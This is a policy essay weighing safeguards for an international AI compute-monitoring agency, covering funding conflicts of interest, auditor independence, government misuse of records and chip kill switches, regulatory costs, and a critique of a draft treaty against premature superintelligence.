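*An IAEA for AI*, an open letter posted on a personal website in June 2026, proposed that Anthropic put up about $1 billion to found an international verification agency. At $1 million per inspector per year, that would pay for about 100 inspectors for ten years. The agency's first job would be to commission a method for proving how much compute a training run used without exposing the model. The letter was drafted with Anthropic's own model, Claude.

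The author admits that the agency would depend on a company it was meant to check, and compares this with the Gates Foundation's role at the World Health Organization (WHO). According to BMJ Group's summary of a 2025 study, the foundation gave the WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, and supplied 9.5 percent of its revenue from 2010 to 2023. Almost 60 percent of the foundation's money went to polio, and less than 1 percent went to non-communicable diseases, which cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide.

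The researchers put much of the blame on governments, which had not raised their fixed dues enough in four decades. The WHO therefore relies on voluntary contributions for about nine-tenths of its income, and donors decide how it spends nearly all of that money. Its dependence on the foundation may be growing. Undark (2025) reported that the foundation was about to become its main funder after the United States withdrew.

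Anthropic's position would be more awkward than the Gates Foundation's, because Anthropic would be the first donor to an agency that also inspected the company. The foundation influenced the WHO's priorities by providing about a tenth of the WHO's revenue, but the WHO does not inspect the foundation.

The letter proposes two safeguards. An independent account would hold the money until a set number of other contributors joined, and every company that wanted recognition as a legitimate leading developer would have to pay. These safeguards would stop one company from dominating the agency, but AI companies together would still be paying their own inspector. The payment requirement would also make it harder for a new developer to gain recognition.

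Banning company money might not be enough either. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* describes a separate charity, created in 2020, that raises money for the WHO from companies and other sources the WHO can't freely use.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a better safeguard. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The trial covered 473 factories, according to 3ie, which collects evaluations of development programs. For 233 of them, the researchers changed the system:

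- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI monitor could copy this arrangement by charging every large holder a fee in proportion to its compute and choosing the auditors itself. But far fewer people can audit a leading AI developer than can measure factory pollution, and many of them have worked for the companies they would check.

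Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2024 compute paper, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits so that AI companies don't "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. People with industry experience know where to look for problems, but auditors who hope to work for a company they audit have a reason to go easy on it.

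Companies can also influence a monitor by shaping its rules. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want to set the terms of their own safety rules while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the companies' warnings distract from present harms such as AI's use in war. If the companies' priorities shaped the monitor's work, it might test models for future catastrophes but not track how many chips armies rent.

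### Governments with access to the records

Suppose a group of Uyghur exiles rents 24 H100s to search leaked police files. If the monitor recorded every customer using more than 16 H100s, the lowest cluster threshold in current proposals, its records would include the group's name. Chinese officials with access to those records could learn who the exiles were and which data center to hack.

A high threshold for monitoring is the simplest protection. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost at least $100 million, far more than any dissident group could pay. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centers, so a monitor could ignore nearly all chips.

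This protection may not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a monitor would have to lower a threshold of 10,000 H100s to about 14 within six years to keep catching equally capable models. A monitor concerned only with the most capable models could keep the threshold high, because those models have needed more compute over time.

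Governments also find new uses for records that already exist. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained international payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. A 2010 agreement required Europol, the European Union's police agency, to check each American request. The next year, Europol's data protection supervisors found that Europol had approved every request even though the written requests were too vague to check.

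A power to switch off chips remotely would be more dangerous than access to records. Sastry and colleagues think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, partly because hackers could use the switch too. One protection is to require several parties to agree before anyone can use it, as with some nuclear weapons. That would stop the US government from disabling Chinese chips on its own, but it would not protect a Brazilian company that both the US and Chinese governments disliked.

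### Costs that protect the largest holders

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thinks the leading AI companies are using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). He was talking mainly about attracting investors and chip suppliers, but regulation can also protect large companies from smaller rivals.

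Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If complying with a monitoring rule cost every holder $100,000 a year, the owner of sixteen would pay a fifth of the hardware's price annually, while the owner of 10,000 would pay about 0.03 percent.

European privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can increase market concentration. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

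Requiring declarations only for holdings above a high threshold would burden the largest holders and exempt small ones. Licences are riskier because the issuer can refuse them. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a mid-sized training run would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so either country could block a competitor from a third country.

### Is the present course more dangerous?

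Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the central control of chips, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers in their proposed treaty. But they think the present course is worse, because they expect a private company to build superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at all mental work, with little public oversight. If it obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they might be able to rule permanently. The treaty would prevent this and give governments time to prepare.

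The comparison depends on how likely each kind of abuse is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treaty cut the chance of a few people seizing lasting control through superintelligence from 20 to 5 percent. It would still increase the overall risk of dictatorship if it added more than a 15 percent chance of governments using its powers to seize such control. Scher and colleagues estimate neither risk. They also compare the treaty mainly with doing little, rather than with chip declarations and domestic audits, which would give governments fewer new powers to abuse.

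Several articles of the draft create openings for abuse:

- An executive council, at first only the United States and China, appoints the monitoring body's head, sets its budget, judges disputes and can amend the treaty without a vote of the other members.
- The monitoring body must pass everything it learns about compliance to both governments without filtering it. For larger training runs, this could include a developer's code.
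- An inspection of a suspicious site needs the whole council's consent, so either government could block one on its own soil.
- Military and intelligence data centers may get less intrusive checks.
- Officials may track where AI researchers work and interview them, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government supervising.
- A country that leaves must first give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and could still face military action.

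The draft also contains safeguards. Neither government can run the council alone, members must offer asylum to whistleblowers, and emergency rule changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. These provisions protect the United States and China from each other fairly well, but they do much less for third countries, or for an American or Chinese dissident whose own government sits on the council.

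The treaty would also let governments keep their existing AI, which they could still use for surveillance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once existing models could do catastrophic harm, monitors would need more invasive controls on how people run them. Models have become far more capable since they published the draft in November 2025.

Their claim is therefore plausible as a warning about companies if superintelligence is near and controllable, but they haven't shown that the treaty would reduce the overall danger of dictatorship. The claim also can't justify a more modest monitor, which wouldn't prevent superintelligence and so would have to be safe enough without that benefit.

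### Appointments, records, appeals and expiry

Inspectors should work for the monitor, as they did in the second UN weapons inspection commission for Iraq, rather than be on loan from governments. The monitor could assign them at random and bar them for, say, two years from joining any company they had inspected. States will want to reject suspected spies, but an unlimited right to reject inspectors invites abuse. In September 2023 Iran used its legal right to exclude several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Limiting each state to a fixed number of refusals a year would make such exclusions harder.

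Raw records, such as customer names and job logs, could stay in the data center or with a domestic regulator. The monitor would receive only chip totals and a yes or no on compliance. To see a name, an inspector would have to give an independent panel specific reasons, which the requests that Europol approved lacked. But a legislature worried about its own president would need separate access to the records, to learn who is using the government's chips.

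Only states can bring complaints under the draft treaty's dispute procedure. Companies, customers and researchers also need a quick way to appeal. In July 2021 Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, on an Interpol alert that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the alert within weeks because its rules forbid political cases, but Morocco held him until February 2025.

The UN's sanctions list for al-Qaida has a stronger appeals process. If its ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the name comes off unless the whole sanctions committee objects or one member refers the case to the Security Council. Most people who have completed the process have come off the list. A compute monitor could use the same default for anyone who challenged a penalty.

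Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute rules at least once a year, but officials can still keep a power they want after a review. An expiry date is a slightly stronger check, because the power lapses unless legislators renew it. Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2012, 2018 and 2024, though the 2024 deadline gave critics a chance to tighten the rules on searching the collected data for Americans' communications.

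The draft treaty has no end date. A monitor's more intrusive powers (access to customer names and any power to disable chips) could instead end after three years unless two-thirds of all members voted to renew them. Chip declarations could still be permanent, since gaps would make the records much less useful.
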